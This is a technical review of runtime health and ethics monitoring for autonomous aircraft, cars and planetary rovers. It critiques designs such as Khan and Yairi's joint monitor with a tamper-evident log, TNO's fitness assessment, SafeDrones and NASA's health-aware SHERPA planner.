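Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* describes a NASA design with an integrity manager, which checks each component's health and whether inputs remain consistent as the aircraft moves. Without these checks, false data could cause the backup to take over from a sound main controller. The design also adds a second switch that starts emergency functions, such as a forced landing, when the inputs become unreliable, while the safety monitors continue to work.

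A separate processor keeps the monitor running if the main computer crashes or overheats, but it adds weight, wiring and power use. In a hypothetical example, adding a 10-watt computer to a drone that needs 490 watts to fly would shorten each flight by about 2%, before counting the computer's weight. The monitor's own processor can also fail. Sánchez and colleagues discuss copying monitors across several computers, so that the remaining copies can still produce a verdict after a crash. Each copy adds more weight, wiring and power use, and the copies must exchange messages and resolve disagreements.

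Some engineers put the monitor on a dedicated chip. R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit), which grew out of the health monitor that Schumann, Rozier and colleagues designed for NASA's Swift aircraft, can run on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. R2U2 reads the messages that the aircraft's sensors and computers already exchange, checks them against rules in temporal logic, and passes the results to a probabilistic model that estimates which part has failed. It takes no processing time from the flight computer, and engineers can add it without changing the flight software.

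| Separation | What it protects against | What can still affect both sides | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different kind of sensor | A fault or blind spot in one sensor | Calibration, power supply, shared software | Equipment, calibration, handling disagreements |
| Second processor | A crash or damage in the main computer | False sensor data, power supply | Weight, power, communication delays |
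| Dedicated monitoring chip | Flight-software crashes and overload | False sensor data, power supply, errors in the rules | An extra circuit board, specialist design and testing |

A dedicated chip can check only the data it receives. If the flight computer doesn't send its estimate of where people are standing, R2U2 cannot check the distance to them unless engineers add that message or another sensor. Bits in the chip's own memory can also flip, so the chip needs error correction or regular checks.

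## A joint design for health and ethics monitoring in aircraft

Khan and Yairi published their joint design in October 2025. It connects a hardware monitor and an ethics monitor through an event manager, which compares their alerts and chooses a response. The design also keeps a log that regulators can check for tampering. Khan and Yairi want engineers to treat a broken ethical rule as a form of degradation, so that the system detects and recovers from it as it would from a worn part.

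The two monitors share alerts and a log, but each keeps its own algorithms. Khan and Yairi write that integration here does not mean "merging algorithms into a single block".

### From readings to a response

The design sends a health module data about the aircraft's hardware, such as vibration, fuel level and temperature. It sends an ethics module data about the decision software, such as the software's confidence in a choice and the cost it assigns to a planned path.

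The health module uses residuals, a Kalman filter and, optionally, an autoencoder. It reports a status (OK, degraded or critical) and an estimate of remaining useful life.

The ethics module first filters proposed actions, much as Arkin's ethical governor does. It has three hard limits:

- The aircraft must stay outside no-fly zones.
- The risk to bystanders must not exceed a set maximum.
- The probability of a hardware failure must not exceed a set threshold.

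It then scores the actions that pass by weighing passenger safety against public safety and subtracting a penalty for breaking softer rules. A separate check flags choices that differ sharply from the usual pattern.

The third limit uses the health module's forecast, so the two modules are less separate than the split data suggest. As written, the limit would also make the filter reject the flight home if the pump's risk of failure is already above the threshold, because the risk is then too high for every action. A separate algorithm in the paper avoids this problem by ordering a return to base.

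The event manager responds to the two alerts as follows:

| Health alert | Ethics alert | Response |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Continue the mission |
| Critical | None | Return to base or make a controlled emergency landing |
| None | Critical | Override the decision, for example by diverting around a no-fly zone |
| Critical | Critical | Put life first, abort the mission, return to base and alert a human |
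| Moderate | Moderate | Reduce the payload or range and continue with closer monitoring |

Three alert levels on each side give nine combinations, and the table covers five. The paper's pseudocode covers the rest. Any critical alert triggers a fixed response, and when neither alert is critical, the event manager chooses the action with the highest score:

U(a) = α S_phys(a) + β S_eth(a) − γ R_conflict(a)

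For each possible action a, S_phys is a score for physical safety, S_eth is a score for ethical compliance, and R_conflict is the risk of violating both at once. Engineers set the weights α, β and γ, but Khan and Yairi give no values for them. Using the formula only for milder alerts is sensible because a good physical safety score could otherwise cancel out a critical ethical violation.

When both alerts are critical, the event manager applies a strict priority order: life, then law, then preserving the system, then the mission, then efficiency.

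The ethics filter can override this order. Suppose the wildfire drone's pump is close to failure, and the route home that is safest for people on the ground crosses the corner of a no-fly zone. The drone should take that route because life ranks above law. But the filter rejects any action that enters a no-fly zone, so the event manager might never evaluate it. Khan and Yairi do not explain whether the filter or the ranking takes precedence.

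### An emergency landing in a field or a lake

In the first of three case studies, an electric aircraft has a rotor fault and a rapidly weakening battery. It can land in a nearby suburban field or on a more distant lake. The flight software accounts only for the passengers and selects the field. The ethics module scores both sites and redirects the aircraft to the lake 1.9 seconds later.

The score gives passengers and the public a weight of 0.5 each:

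| | Field | Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger survival | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Public safety | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Penalty for exposing bystanders to risk | 0.30 | 0 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.875 |

The paper reports 0.55 for the field, but its own numbers give 0.45 + 0.25 − 0.30 = 0.40. The lake is the better option with either value. Halving the penalty gives 0.55, so the paper may have mistakenly applied the weight of 0.5 to that term as well.

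A more serious problem is that the score counts the risk to bystanders twice. It lowers the field's public safety score and also incurs the penalty. This makes the weights almost irrelevant. If w is the weight on passengers and 1 − w is the weight on the public, the totals are:

Field: 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) − 0.3 = 0.2 + 0.4w

Lake: 0.8w + 0.95(1 − w) = 0.95 − 0.15w

The field would score higher than the lake only if w exceeded 1.36, which is impossible. Even with all the weight on passengers, the lake scores 0.8 and the field 0.6, although the passengers are safer in the field. Without the penalty, the field scores higher once w exceeds about 0.82.

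The penalty also makes the result insensitive to the aircraft's condition. If the battery were too weak for anyone aboard to survive the flight to the lake, the lake would still score 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, against 0.40 for the field. The ethics module would therefore select the lake, killing everyone aboard to avoid a 30% chance of harming the public (the paper's bar chart gives this figure for the field). Without the penalty, the module would choose the field whenever the chance of survival at the lake fell below 45%.

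Khan and Yairi have a reason to give bystanders extra protection, because bystanders never consented to the risk, whereas passengers accept some danger by boarding. But a designer who holds this view should put it in the weights, where a regulator can see how much extra protection bystanders get and dispute the amount.

The priority order cannot settle this case because lives are at stake on both sides of the choice. The scores also leave out how many people are at risk. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are four passengers and that the 30% chance of harm is a chance of killing one bystander. The expected number of deaths is then 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 at the field and 0.8 at the lake, so the field is slightly better. If the accident would kill two bystanders, the field's figure rises to 1.0 and the lake is better.

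If both sites pass the hard limits, choosing between them is a matter of soft ethics, in the sense used in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*. This is a reason not to treat one pair of fixed weights as correct for every landing.

### Turning back from the fire

The second case study is the wildfire drone with a failing fuel pump. The rule sends the drone back to base when the pump's remaining useful life is shorter than the flight home, but by then the pump is already predicted to fail on the way. For example, a drone 22 minutes from base would keep filming with 23 minutes of pump life left and turn back with 21. A better rule would send the drone back while the remaining life still exceeded the flight time by a safety margin.

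The forecast in this case is also inconsistent. Khan and Yairi give the probability that the pump has failed by time t as:

P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here λ is the failure rate. The log lists a risk of 50% at time 60 and 80% at time 80, with no time units stated. No single value of λ fits both, because the formula reaches 50% when λt = ln 2 and 80% when λt = ln 5, so the second time must be about 2.32 times the first. If the risk is 50% at time 60, it doesn't reach 80% until about time 139.

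The formula is also a poor model of wear because its failure rate is constant. It gives a pump that has run for 80 units the same chance of failing in the next minute as a new one. A curve with a rising failure rate, such as the Weibull curve engineers often use for wear, fits the logged times much better.

The choice of curve affects whether the drone gets home. The log shows it landing safely at time 102, after a return flight of 22 units. This table assumes that the pump is still working at time 80:

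| Failure curve | 50% risk | 80% risk | Average remaining life at time 80 | Chance of lasting 22 more units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, fitted to the 50% time | 60 | 139 | 87 | 78% |
| Constant rate, fitted to the 80% time | 34 | 80 | 50 | 64% |
| Rising rate (Weibull), fitted to both | 60 | 80 | 13 | 19% |

With either constant rate, the average remaining life is well above 22 units and never shrinks, so the rule would not have triggered a return. With the rising rate, the rule does trigger a return, but about four in five drones would crash on the way home. The safe landing in the log therefore does not show that turning back at 80% is safe.

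An ordinary health monitor with a sensible threshold could have triggered the return that Khan and Yairi describe as an ethics override. An ethical question does arise if the drone's pictures help to warn people in the fire's path. The priority order ranks the drone's survival above its mission, so the drone would return unless the designers counted those pictures as protecting life. The case study counts them only as part of the mission's value.

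### Ten drones beside a no-fly zone

The third case study simulates a swarm of ten drones near a temporary no-fly zone. The health module detects GPS drift when the reported position differs from the true position by more than a threshold:

|reported position − true position| > threshold

The health and ethics checks both use the drone's true position, which is available in a simulator but not on a real drone. The ethics module uses it to check whether the drone is inside the zone. In flight, both checks would need a second source of position data.

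This case is still the best argument for a joint log. The log records a GPS fault on drone 6 at time 210, a veto of its path into the zone at 214 and a change of heading at 215. With both the fault and the veto recorded, an engineer would check the GPS receiver first instead of looking for a mistake in the route planner, which might take days.

Khan and Yairi also measure how evenly the swarm shares the risk of flying near the zone. Each drone's score is its time near the zone divided by the total for all the drones, so an even split among ten drones gives each a score of 0.1. If drone 6 spends 12 minutes near the zone and the other nine spend 2 minutes each, drone 6 scores 12 / 30 = 0.4.

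They call this fairness, but make clear that they do not think drones have moral claims. The score works better as a sign of a fault or a badly divided task. It could mislead as a safety measure, because ten drones that each spent an hour at the boundary would also score a perfect 0.1. If one drone had spent more time there than the rest, an operator could improve the score by sending the other nine closer to the zone.

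### The missing simulation results

Khan and Yairi make their strongest claim for the joint design in the abstract. They report that across Monte Carlo simulations (repeated runs with random variation), it consistently reduced "combined integrity losses", which they define as missed failures plus ethical violations, compared with either module alone.

The body of the paper does not report these results. It does not give the number of runs, what varied between them or the losses for any of the three setups. The case studies follow single scenarios and include log excerpts. The abstract also reports that logging adds only a modest delay, but the paper contains no measurement of this delay, and its delay figures for different blockchains come from other studies. Khan and Yairi offer the simulation code on request.

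Even with full results, a comparison with each module alone would be too easy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test contains 10 hardware failures and 10 ethical violations, and each module catches 9 of the 10 events it can detect:

| Setup | Missed failures | Ethical violations | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health module only | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Ethics module only | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Both modules, no event manager | 1 | 1 | 2 |
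| Both modules with an event manager | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The joint design cuts the loss from 11 to 2, but so do two modules that never exchange information. To show that the event manager helps, a test would have to compare the last two rows in situations where the modules select different actions. The measure should also count false alarms, since an aircraft that never took off would have no losses.

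None of the three case studies contains such a disagreement. In the emergency landing, the health module reports the faults but does not favor either site. In the pump case, both modules support going home, and in the swarm, both support correcting the course. Khan and Yairi had planned a conflict for the pump case, in which the health module would recommend an immediate diversion and the ethics module would advise against it because the route crossed a restricted civilian zone, but the case they report has no such zone.

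In their review of earlier work, Khan and Yairi warn that without numerical comparisons, "claims about the benefits of integration remain largely conceptual", which is also true of their own paper. The paper specifies what each module receives and reports, and how the alerts could lead to a response, in enough detail for others to build and test the design. But it does not show that the design prevents more harm than separate monitors, or that the design runs fast enough on a flight computer.

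### What goes into the log

Each log entry records the time, type and severity of an event, and the module that reported it. For each decision, the log also stores the chosen action, its score, the weights and any rule that applied. This would let an investigator recalculate the score, and would have exposed the error in the emergency landing.

The pseudocode mistakenly puts the instruction to write to the log after the event manager returns its answer, so a program that copied the code exactly would never log a decision.

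The design uses methods such as SHAP to explain each alert. SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to a result by comparing results with and without that input, across many combinations of the others. An exact calculation with 20 inputs involves about a million combinations, so Khan and Yairi suggest using faster approximations or explaining only safety-critical decisions.

The paper's sample explanation for an override at a no-fly zone lists wind speed (+0.31), GPS confidence (−0.22) and map data (+0.18). But a rule against entering the zone depends only on the aircraft's position and the boundary, so wind cannot be the reason for the veto, though it may explain why the planner proposed that route. For a fixed rule, stating the rule and the measured distance would be shorter and more accurate.

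### How a hash chain reveals changes

The log uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value. Changing the data almost certainly changes the value. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_t = H(E_t ‖ h_(t−1))

Here E_t is the new entry, h_(t−1) is the previous hash, and ‖ means joining the two before applying the hash function H.

A toy version shows the effect. Let each hash be the last two digits of the entry plus three times the previous hash, starting from 10. Someone later changes the second entry from 45 to 46:

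| Original entry | Original hash | Altered entry | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 42 | 12 | 42 |
| 45 | 71 | 46 | 72 |
| 7 | 20 | 7 | 23 |

The change alters every later hash, so the last one is now 23 instead of 20. (Real hashes are far longer, and it is impractical to find a different entry that gives the same value.) However, an operator who controls the whole log can also replace all the later hashes. The new chain is consistent, and only someone who had kept the old value of 20 would notice the change.

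Khan and Yairi call the log "immutable", which is too strong for a hash chain alone. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, stress that someone must examine a log to detect tampering. A dishonest log keeper could roll the log back and start a new branch, or show different versions to different people. In their design, the log keeper signs a summary of the log after each new event. Outside auditors collect these summaries and demand proof that each one agrees with the earlier ones.

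### Blockchain or signed recorder

Khan and Yairi propose a blockchain, a log that many computers copy and extend under shared rules. Frequent entries would go to Hyperledger Fabric, which only approved organizations such as manufacturers, operators and regulators can join. At intervals, the system would also post a hash of recent entries to Ethereum, a public blockchain. It would store raw sensor data elsewhere because there is too much to put on a blockchain.

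A simpler alternative is a signed recorder. The aircraft keeps its own hash chain, signs the latest hash with a secret key and regularly sends it to a few outside parties, such as the regulator and the insurer. If the operator later rewrites the log, it will no longer match the hashes those parties hold.

The main argument for a blockchain is that whoever keeps the records may have a reason to change them. In *Black Block Recorder*, White, Caiazza and colleagues (2019) consider a manufacturer that alters or cuts short a robot's log after an accident. In their system, a recorder in a protected part of the robot's computer hashes each message, and a blockchain stores some of the hashes. Both the robot and the recorder must sign, so a forger would need both keys to add false entries.

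The extra load was small in their tests. A small wheeled robot recorded about 1.4 megabytes per second. Sending every hash to the blockchain took about 400 kilobits per second, and sending one per data stream each second took about 110 kilobits, or 1% of the recording rate. Sending fewer hashes still reveals tampering but locates it less precisely. Salimi, Peña Queralta and Westerlund (2022), in *Hyperledger Fabric Blockchain and ROS 2 Integration for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, connected Fabric to robots doing an inventory task and found no significant loss of performance. These results make the idea plausible for aircraft, but ground robots seldom lose their network connection for as long as a drone behind a mountain might.

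Wüst and Gervais argue in *Do you need a Blockchain?* that if only one party writes to a log, a blockchain is slower than an ordinary database and adds no guarantee. It is also unnecessary when everyone accepts a trusted third party that is always online. A blockchain with restricted membership makes sense when several known parties need to write to the same record and do not trust one another.

A single aircraft's recorder is close to the one-writer case, and aviation already has regulators and accident investigators who could hold copies of the hashes, so the signed recorder seems the better choice for a single aircraft. A blockchain is easier to justify for a swarm whose drones belong to competing companies, or for flights between countries that do not accept each other's regulators as record keepers.

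A log can also be fast without a blockchain. Crosby and Wallach's log handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. It arranges the hashes in a tree, so proving that one event belongs to a log of 80 million takes about 3 kilobytes, compared with up to 800 megabytes for a simple chain. White and colleagues still chose chains, because adding an entry to a tree takes more computation as the log grows, and robots have less computing power than the auditors who check the logs later.

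Some weaknesses affect both options:

- If a faulty GPS receiver reports the wrong position, either log will faithfully preserve the error. Wüst and Gervais make the same point about supply chains, where someone can enter false data about a delivery.
- If the aircraft sends a hash once a minute, a crash can leave up to a minute of entries with no outside copy. Investigators will often need that minute most, so the recorder must also survive the crash and protect its key.
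- A log that nobody can edit can hold private data, or data that people later take out of context. Khan and Yairi worry that a record of the software considering an unethical option could create legal liability even if the aircraft never acted on it.

Storing only hashes in the shared log eases the privacy problem because the operator can delete the underlying data. Crosby and Wallach's tree also lets a log keeper remove old events under agreed rules and prove that it removed nothing else.

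### Other limits and the path to certification

Khan and Yairi acknowledge that running forecasts, ethics checks, explanations and blockchain software together could overload an aircraft's computer. They suggest dedicated chips or careful optimization to keep monitoring from slowing the flight controls. They also acknowledge that written rules have the usual gaps and that countries weigh risks against each other differently. An aircraft crossing a border might therefore need to switch to different risk weights, though they do not propose a way to do this.

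No standard covers both kinds of monitoring. Khan and Yairi propose extending existing aviation standards for software and safety assessment, and expect that regulators may one day require an "ethical black box" alongside the flight recorder.

Road vehicles are closer to having a recording requirement. UN News (2026) reports that new international rules require automated vehicles to store safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight. The United Nations (2026) received the draft regulation on July 28, and the regulation will be considered adopted unless countries object within six months of the official notice. That period had not ended by early December.

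EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover technical assurance, human factors and ethics, and prepare the industry for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Khan and Yairi's event manager goes further because it can override a decision before any human has seen it.

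The ethical topics also differ. A presentation published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, lists human attachment to AI, privacy, unfair bias, effects on society and the loss of human skills among the subjects of EASA's ethics assessment. None of these would settle whether an aircraft should land in the field or on the lake. The technical side of EASA's approach fits the joint design better, because it includes performance monitoring in the evidence that an AI system works reliably within its declared operating conditions. A manufacturer could use the health and decision logs as part of that evidence but would still have to justify the weights and thresholds separately.

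## Two other designs: fitness assessment and health-aware planning

Khan and Yairi's design monitors hardware and decisions in separate modules and compares their alerts afterward. Two other designs combine them earlier. Researchers at the Dutch organization TNO assess a car's camera, its vision software and the weather in one model. A group from NASA and Stanford proposes putting the condition of the hardware into the planner, so no separate health module can conflict with it.

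### Healthy means good enough for the conditions

*Meets Expectations* (Borth, Tiemann and Barbini, 2026) defines an AI-based system as healthy if it can achieve acceptable success rates, now and for the foreseeable future, under reasonably expected conditions. By this definition, a car can become less healthy without any part of it changing. For example, its detector (the neural network that finds people and vehicles in camera images) becomes less suited to its environment if people take up riding unicycles, which it was never trained to recognize.

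Their example is a car that detects pedestrians by camera. They describe it with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. Rain, fog and scratches on the lens reduce the contrast of the image, and the camera's electronics add noise. Contrast, noise and the quality of the detector determine how often the car detects a pedestrian. The team measured the detector's probabilities in the CARLA driving simulator and on annotated synthetic video, because a neural network has no readable rules to derive them from.

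The model can also run backward, from an observed effect to its probable causes, using Bayes' rule:

P(cause | evidence) = P(evidence | cause) × P(cause) / P(evidence)

In this illustration with invented figures, 5% of lenses are badly scratched:

| | Dry weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of low contrast with a good lens | 2% | 50% |
| Chance of low contrast with a scratched lens | 60% | 90% |
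| Chance that the lens is scratched, given low contrast | 61% | 9% |

The same poor image points to the lens in dry weather but hardly at all in rain, because rain is enough to explain it.

The evidence can also be a rate, such as "contrast is too low in 30% of images". A rate is useful because even a detector that is working properly sometimes misses a person in one image and finds the same person in a nearly identical one, so a single miss is weak evidence of a fault.

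### A bad signal or an unfit detector

When a car detects too few pedestrians, the model uses the measured contrast and noise of the images to infer the cause. If they are worse than the weather explains, the lens or the electronics are probably at fault. Otherwise, the detector is the more likely cause.

Borth and colleagues show one diagnosis of each kind. In the first, the detection rate was too low. They specified in the model that the rain was within the range the car was designed for, that the lens had no severe scratches, and that the detector normally works once contrast reaches 20 on a scale of 100. The model calculated that more than 53% of the input fell short of the expected signal quality. Borth and colleagues first attribute this to the lens or the signal processing, then say it had to be noise or, less probably, a hardware glitch. Because they had ruled out severe scratches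 in advance, the example shows how the model detects a bad signal but doesn't show how it would identify a bad lens.

In the second diagnosis, the model inferred a probability of about 60% that a contrast of 25 was too low for detection, although that contrast should always have been enough. This points to a problem with the detector. It may need clearer images than it should, or its training data may have left out some of the people it encounters, such as children. The researchers suggest dedicated tests to distinguish between these causes.

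The first diagnosis assumes something that the second contradicts. If engineers set the model to assume that the detector works at contrasts of 20 and above, but it actually failed at 25, the model could attribute the detector's weakness to the signal. A garage might then replace a working camera. Entering the measured contrast and noise, rather than having the model infer them from the detection rate, reduces this risk.

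### Checking detections without the right answers

A car on a real road has no list of the pedestrians it should have detected. If it expects eight to ten on a stretch of road and detects four, the others may be hidden behind parked vans, or there may have been only four. Averaging over many trips smooths out these chance effects, and comparing cars across a fleet can show whether the streets have changed or one car has a problem.

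In a faster check, when the camera detects a pedestrian at 10 meters, the software checks whether it had also detected that person at 20 meters, as it should have in clear weather. A car traveling at 10 m/s that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 13 meters to stop, so a first detection at 10 meters would be too late.

This check covers only people the car eventually detects. If the car never detects someone, there is no late detection to examine, so the worst misses go unrecorded unless another sensor or a collision reveals them.

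### A scratched lens in good weather

Borth and colleagues warn that a lens can deteriorate just as the weather improves, which hides the damage. These invented detection rates show how:

| | Dry | Rain | Wet season (rain half the time) | Dry season (rain a tenth of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lens | 96% | 80% | 88% | 94.4% |
| Scratched lens | 92% | 65% | 78.5% | 89.3% |

If the lens gets scratched as the wet season ends, the detection rate still rises from 88% to 89.3%, so a monitor with a fixed threshold of 85% raises no alarm. Comparing that 89.3% with the 94.4% expected of a clean lens in dry weather reveals the damage months before the rain returns and the rate drops to 78.5%.

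The same model can forecast this drop. Engineers estimate the present wear D₀ and project it forward with a formula such as:

D(t) = D₀ + k tⁿ

The rate of wear is k, and n describes the shape of the wear curve, with n = 1 for steady wear. They enter the projected wear as a range of probabilities, adjust the weather to the coming season and calculate the expected detection rate. If the minimum detection rate is 85%, the scratched lens in the table is acceptable all summer but must be replaced before autumn. They could not have determined this from a forecast of the lens's remaining life that ignored the weather.

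Engineers can also test an upgrade by replacing part of the model. In simulations at 223 locations with pedestrians about 20 meters away, a larger version of the YOLO object detector performed much better than a smaller one. It was also slower, so a full comparison would have to account for the delay.

The paper gives worked examples but does not count correct and incorrect diagnoses, so it does not show how often the method would identify the right cause. The published example also covers only perception, so a car that detected every pedestrian and then drove illegally close to them would count as perfectly fit.

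### Drones that combine hardware reliability with doubt about images

A related European project acts on its assessments. Its hardware part is a tool, described in *SafeDrones* (Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2022), that estimates a drone's probability of failure during flight. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of the parts can make the whole system fail. Sensor readings update the estimates for the battery, motors and processor. For example, the tool lowers its estimate of the processor's life as the processor heats up. With the paper's settings, a processor that should last 1,000 hours on average at 29°C would last about 250 at 70°C.

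In a test based on a power-line inspection, the team simulated a battery fault after 250 seconds, which cut the charge from 80% to 40%, and an overheating processor after 400 seconds. The estimated probability of failure passed the threshold of 0.9 at 500 seconds and triggered an emergency landing. Taken literally, this very high threshold lets a drone keep flying until it has a 90% chance of failing. Aslansefat and colleagues leave the final value to safety experts, and they assume for now that the monitoring makes no errors.

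*Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) joins this tool to SafeML, which measures how much the camera's recent images differ from those used to train the detector. The greater the difference, the less the system relies on the detector. Conditional safety certificates then combine the guarantees each part can currently give, such as "high reliability" or "position accurate to half a meter". Depending on the result, a drone continues, holds its position, returns to base or lands at once, and other drones can take over its task.

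This system does combine hardware reliability with confidence in a learned component, but the results are weaker than the paper suggests. When one drone's battery dropped from 80% to 40%, the ordinary response was to return for a new battery, which gave an availability of 80%. With the new system, the drone kept flying and finished the mission at about 510 seconds, for an availability of 91%. It reached the 0.9 failure threshold just as it finished, so the gain in availability came from accepting more risk, although the paper presents it as an improvement in safety.

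In the perception test, a drone flying high had an uncertainty score above 90%, so it descended. The score fell to about 75%, and the accuracy of its search for people reached 99.8%. The score cannot be a probability of error, since it was still about 75% when accuracy was almost perfect. The paper gives no accuracy for the higher altitude. The team also did not test a weak battery and uncertain images together, a case in which descending for a better view might use charge the drone needs to get home.

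### Health inside the planner

Balaban, Johnson and Kochenderfer, who argued that a forecast of remaining life means little when the machine's own choices affect its wear, would build the health model into the planner. Their framework has five main elements:

| Element | Meaning | Example for a lunar rover |
|---|---|---|
| State, s | Everything relevant about the machine and its surroundings | Position, time, battery charge, motor temperature |
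| Action, a | Something the machine can do | Drive, recharge, let a motor cool |
| Transition, T(s, a, s′) | The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | The chance that an hour's climb heats the motor by 20°C |
| Reward, R(s, a) | The value or cost of taking action a in state s | A gain for reaching a science site, a cost for lost time |
| Belief, b | A probability for each possible state, when sensors leave the true one uncertain | 80% normal friction, 20% increased friction |

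The planner looks for the action with the highest total of present and expected future reward:

U(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) U(s′)]

The sum covers every possible next state s′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

In this scheme, faults are no longer a special category. Balaban and colleagues compare a rover that is losing charge through an electrical fault with a healthy one using more power on difficult ground. Both may need to recharge more often, so the planner may treat them alike. That works for choosing the next stop, but the electrical fault will outlast the difficult ground, so the model must still distinguish the two for planning further ahead. Engineers also need the diagnosis to prevent the fault on the next rover.

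### When a full battery is the wrong goal

In one of their examples, a rover starts with 500 watt-hours of charge, a third of its capacity, and 12 hours of sunlight. It has to drive for four hours, do two hours of scientific work, and drive for another four hours to a charging point. There is a 50% chance that it will have to repeat the work. In sunlight, driving uses 50 watts more than the solar panels supply, and the work uses 50 watts less than they supply. In darkness the rover also needs a heater, and driving drains the battery at 450 watts.

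A health module that always restores the battery to normal would spend the first four hours charging. The planner compares both choices:

| | Charge left if the work succeeds first time | Charge left if it must be repeated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 500 − 200 + 100 − 200 = 200 | 500 − 200 + 200 − 200 = 300 | 250 |
| Charge fully first | 1,500 − 200 + 100 − 1,000 = 400 | 1,500 − 200 + 200 − 1,800 = −300 | 50 |

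Whether a rover's battery has enough charge depends on the plan. The fully charged rover has a 50% chance of being stranded in the dark, while the one that leaves with a third of its charge always arrives.

The example compares the planner with a weak health module, since a separate module with access to the sunlight schedule could also have avoided the mistake. The planner's use of averages is also a problem. If the successful outcome after charging left 900 watt-hours instead of 400, charging would average 300 and the planner would choose it, even though half of such rovers would still be stranded. The reward has to treat a dead rover as the end of the mission, not as a shortfall of 300 watt-hours. The framework allows this, but someone has to specify it.

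A second example supports sharing actions more strongly. Two hours into a rover's six-hour climb, a motor has warmed from 20°C to 60°C, and at 80°C it may suffer permanent damage. A separate health module would mark the motor as faulty, let it cool and restrict the rover to flat or downhill ground, so the planner would abandon the climb. A planner that could schedule the cooling itself would split the drive into three two-hour stretches with an hour's rest between them. The rover would reach the top after eight hours, do an hour's work and have an hour of sunlight left.

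The larger search takes more computing time than two separate searches. According to the formula in Balaban and colleagues, if health actions make up a tenth of all actions, the larger search takes up to 2.9 times as much work when planning ten steps ahead and up to 14 times as much when planning 25 steps ahead.

### Where a legal or ethical rule could enter

Balaban and colleagues note that a designer can set a hard limit by giving a forbidden state a reward of minus infinity, or a soft limit by giving an undesirable state a finite penalty. They do not apply their model to law or ethics. To extend it to the wildfire drone, a designer would include the drone's position relative to the no-fly zone in the state and assign one of these penalties to entering the zone.

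The main attraction is that the drone could avoid a conflict between health and law before it arises. Suppose the legal route home takes 25 minutes and the route through the zone takes 18. If a health monitor waits until the pump has only 20 minutes left, the drone must choose between breaking the law and risking a crash. A planner that models both the pump and the zone can turn the drone around earlier. (A separate health monitor could do so too, if it based its forecast on the legal route.)

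A penalty of minus infinity causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. If a gust has one chance in a million of blowing the drone across the boundary, the expected reward of the whole route is minus infinity. A route 500 meters from the zone would then score no better than one 20 meters away. Designers could instead cap the probability of entering the zone, or use a finite penalty, which sets the trade-off between completing the mission and obeying the law, much as λ set a trade-off for the drone with the failing motor.

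Rules that depend on the past need extra care, because the model assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. For example, the rehabilitation robot's rule about a patient it has "already encouraged" would work only if the state recorded the earlier encouragement. Writing a reward function also doesn't settle how much filming of an evacuation camp is too much if nobody can say what the limit should be.

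### Why emergency response stays separate

Finding the best plan under uncertainty is usually too hard to do exactly, and approximate methods may not produce a good answer in time. Balaban and colleagues therefore assign emergency response to a separate system, which takes over in specified states and returns control to the planner once the machine has left them. Because this system's task is narrower, engineers can calculate and verify its responses in advance. The two systems never run at the same time, so they cannot issue conflicting commands.

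Balaban and colleagues define emergency response as maximizing the chance of preserving the system's integrity, whatever happens to its other goals. This is close to the backup controller in runtime assurance, but the purpose is too narrow for machines near people. It makes sense for a rover on the Moon, but a failing drone might preserve itself best by landing on a crowded sports field.

### From the proposal to a lunar rover

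*Health-aware decision making under uncertainty for complex systems* (Balaban, 2020) turned the proposal into a planning algorithm and an early version of a tool called SHERPA. *SHERPA* (Balaban, Booth and colleagues, 2025) described the tool's use as the main strategic planner for VIPER, a NASA rover that will look for water ice near the Moon's south pole. VIPER's battery lasts about ten hours in shadow. When the Earth drops below the horizon for around two weeks each month, the rover has to park somewhere that never stays dark for more than 50 hours.

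SHERPA builds a plan for the whole mission, finds its weakest points and adds alternatives for them. It then simulates the plan with variations in speed, power use and communications. The team used it to help choose a landing site from 88 candidates and to compare rovers with two and three solar panels (the mission kept three). Zigzagging to keep the Sun's glare out of the cameras would slow the rover, so the team also estimated how various assumed slowdowns would affect the scientific work and the plan's ability to withstand disruptions.

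Balaban, Booth and colleagues report that SHERPA greatly reduced the planners' workload, but they don't compare it with a planner that receives health information from a separate module. The 2019 proposal's central claim, that a unified design performs better, therefore still rests mainly on small worked examples. SHERPA also has not yet run a live mission. VIPER was in final testing in October 2026 and should reach the Moon in 2027, according to Xinhua's *美航空航天局公布月球车最新研发进展及任务规划* (2026).

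Operators also keep more control than the original proposal implies. They can edit SHERPA's plans, and during the mission they will choose among the routes it suggests. Balaban told Aerospace America that the team was positioning it as decision support. Another version is in development for spacecraft too far away for operators to help in this way. It stores the best action for each state in a table that engineers can check before launch. In simulated tests for a proposed mission to Saturn's moon Enceladus, this approach was more accurate than the standard procedure for operating life-detection instruments and needed fewer samples.

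### How the two designs compare

| | Fitness assessment | Health-aware planning |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Success rates and signal quality, compared with what the conditions should allow | The expected reward of each action, given the probable state |
| Who decides | Engineers, who repair, retrain or replace | The planner, using a reward that people wrote; with SHERPA, the operators |
| If the model is wrong | Engineers fix the wrong part or miss a problem | The machine may take a harmful action |

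Both measures can hide harm in an average. If children make up 5% of pedestrians and the car's detection rate for them falls from 95% to 60%, the overall rate drops by only 1.75 percentage points. People have to decide to measure children separately, just as they have to decide how much a reward function penalizes risk to bystanders.

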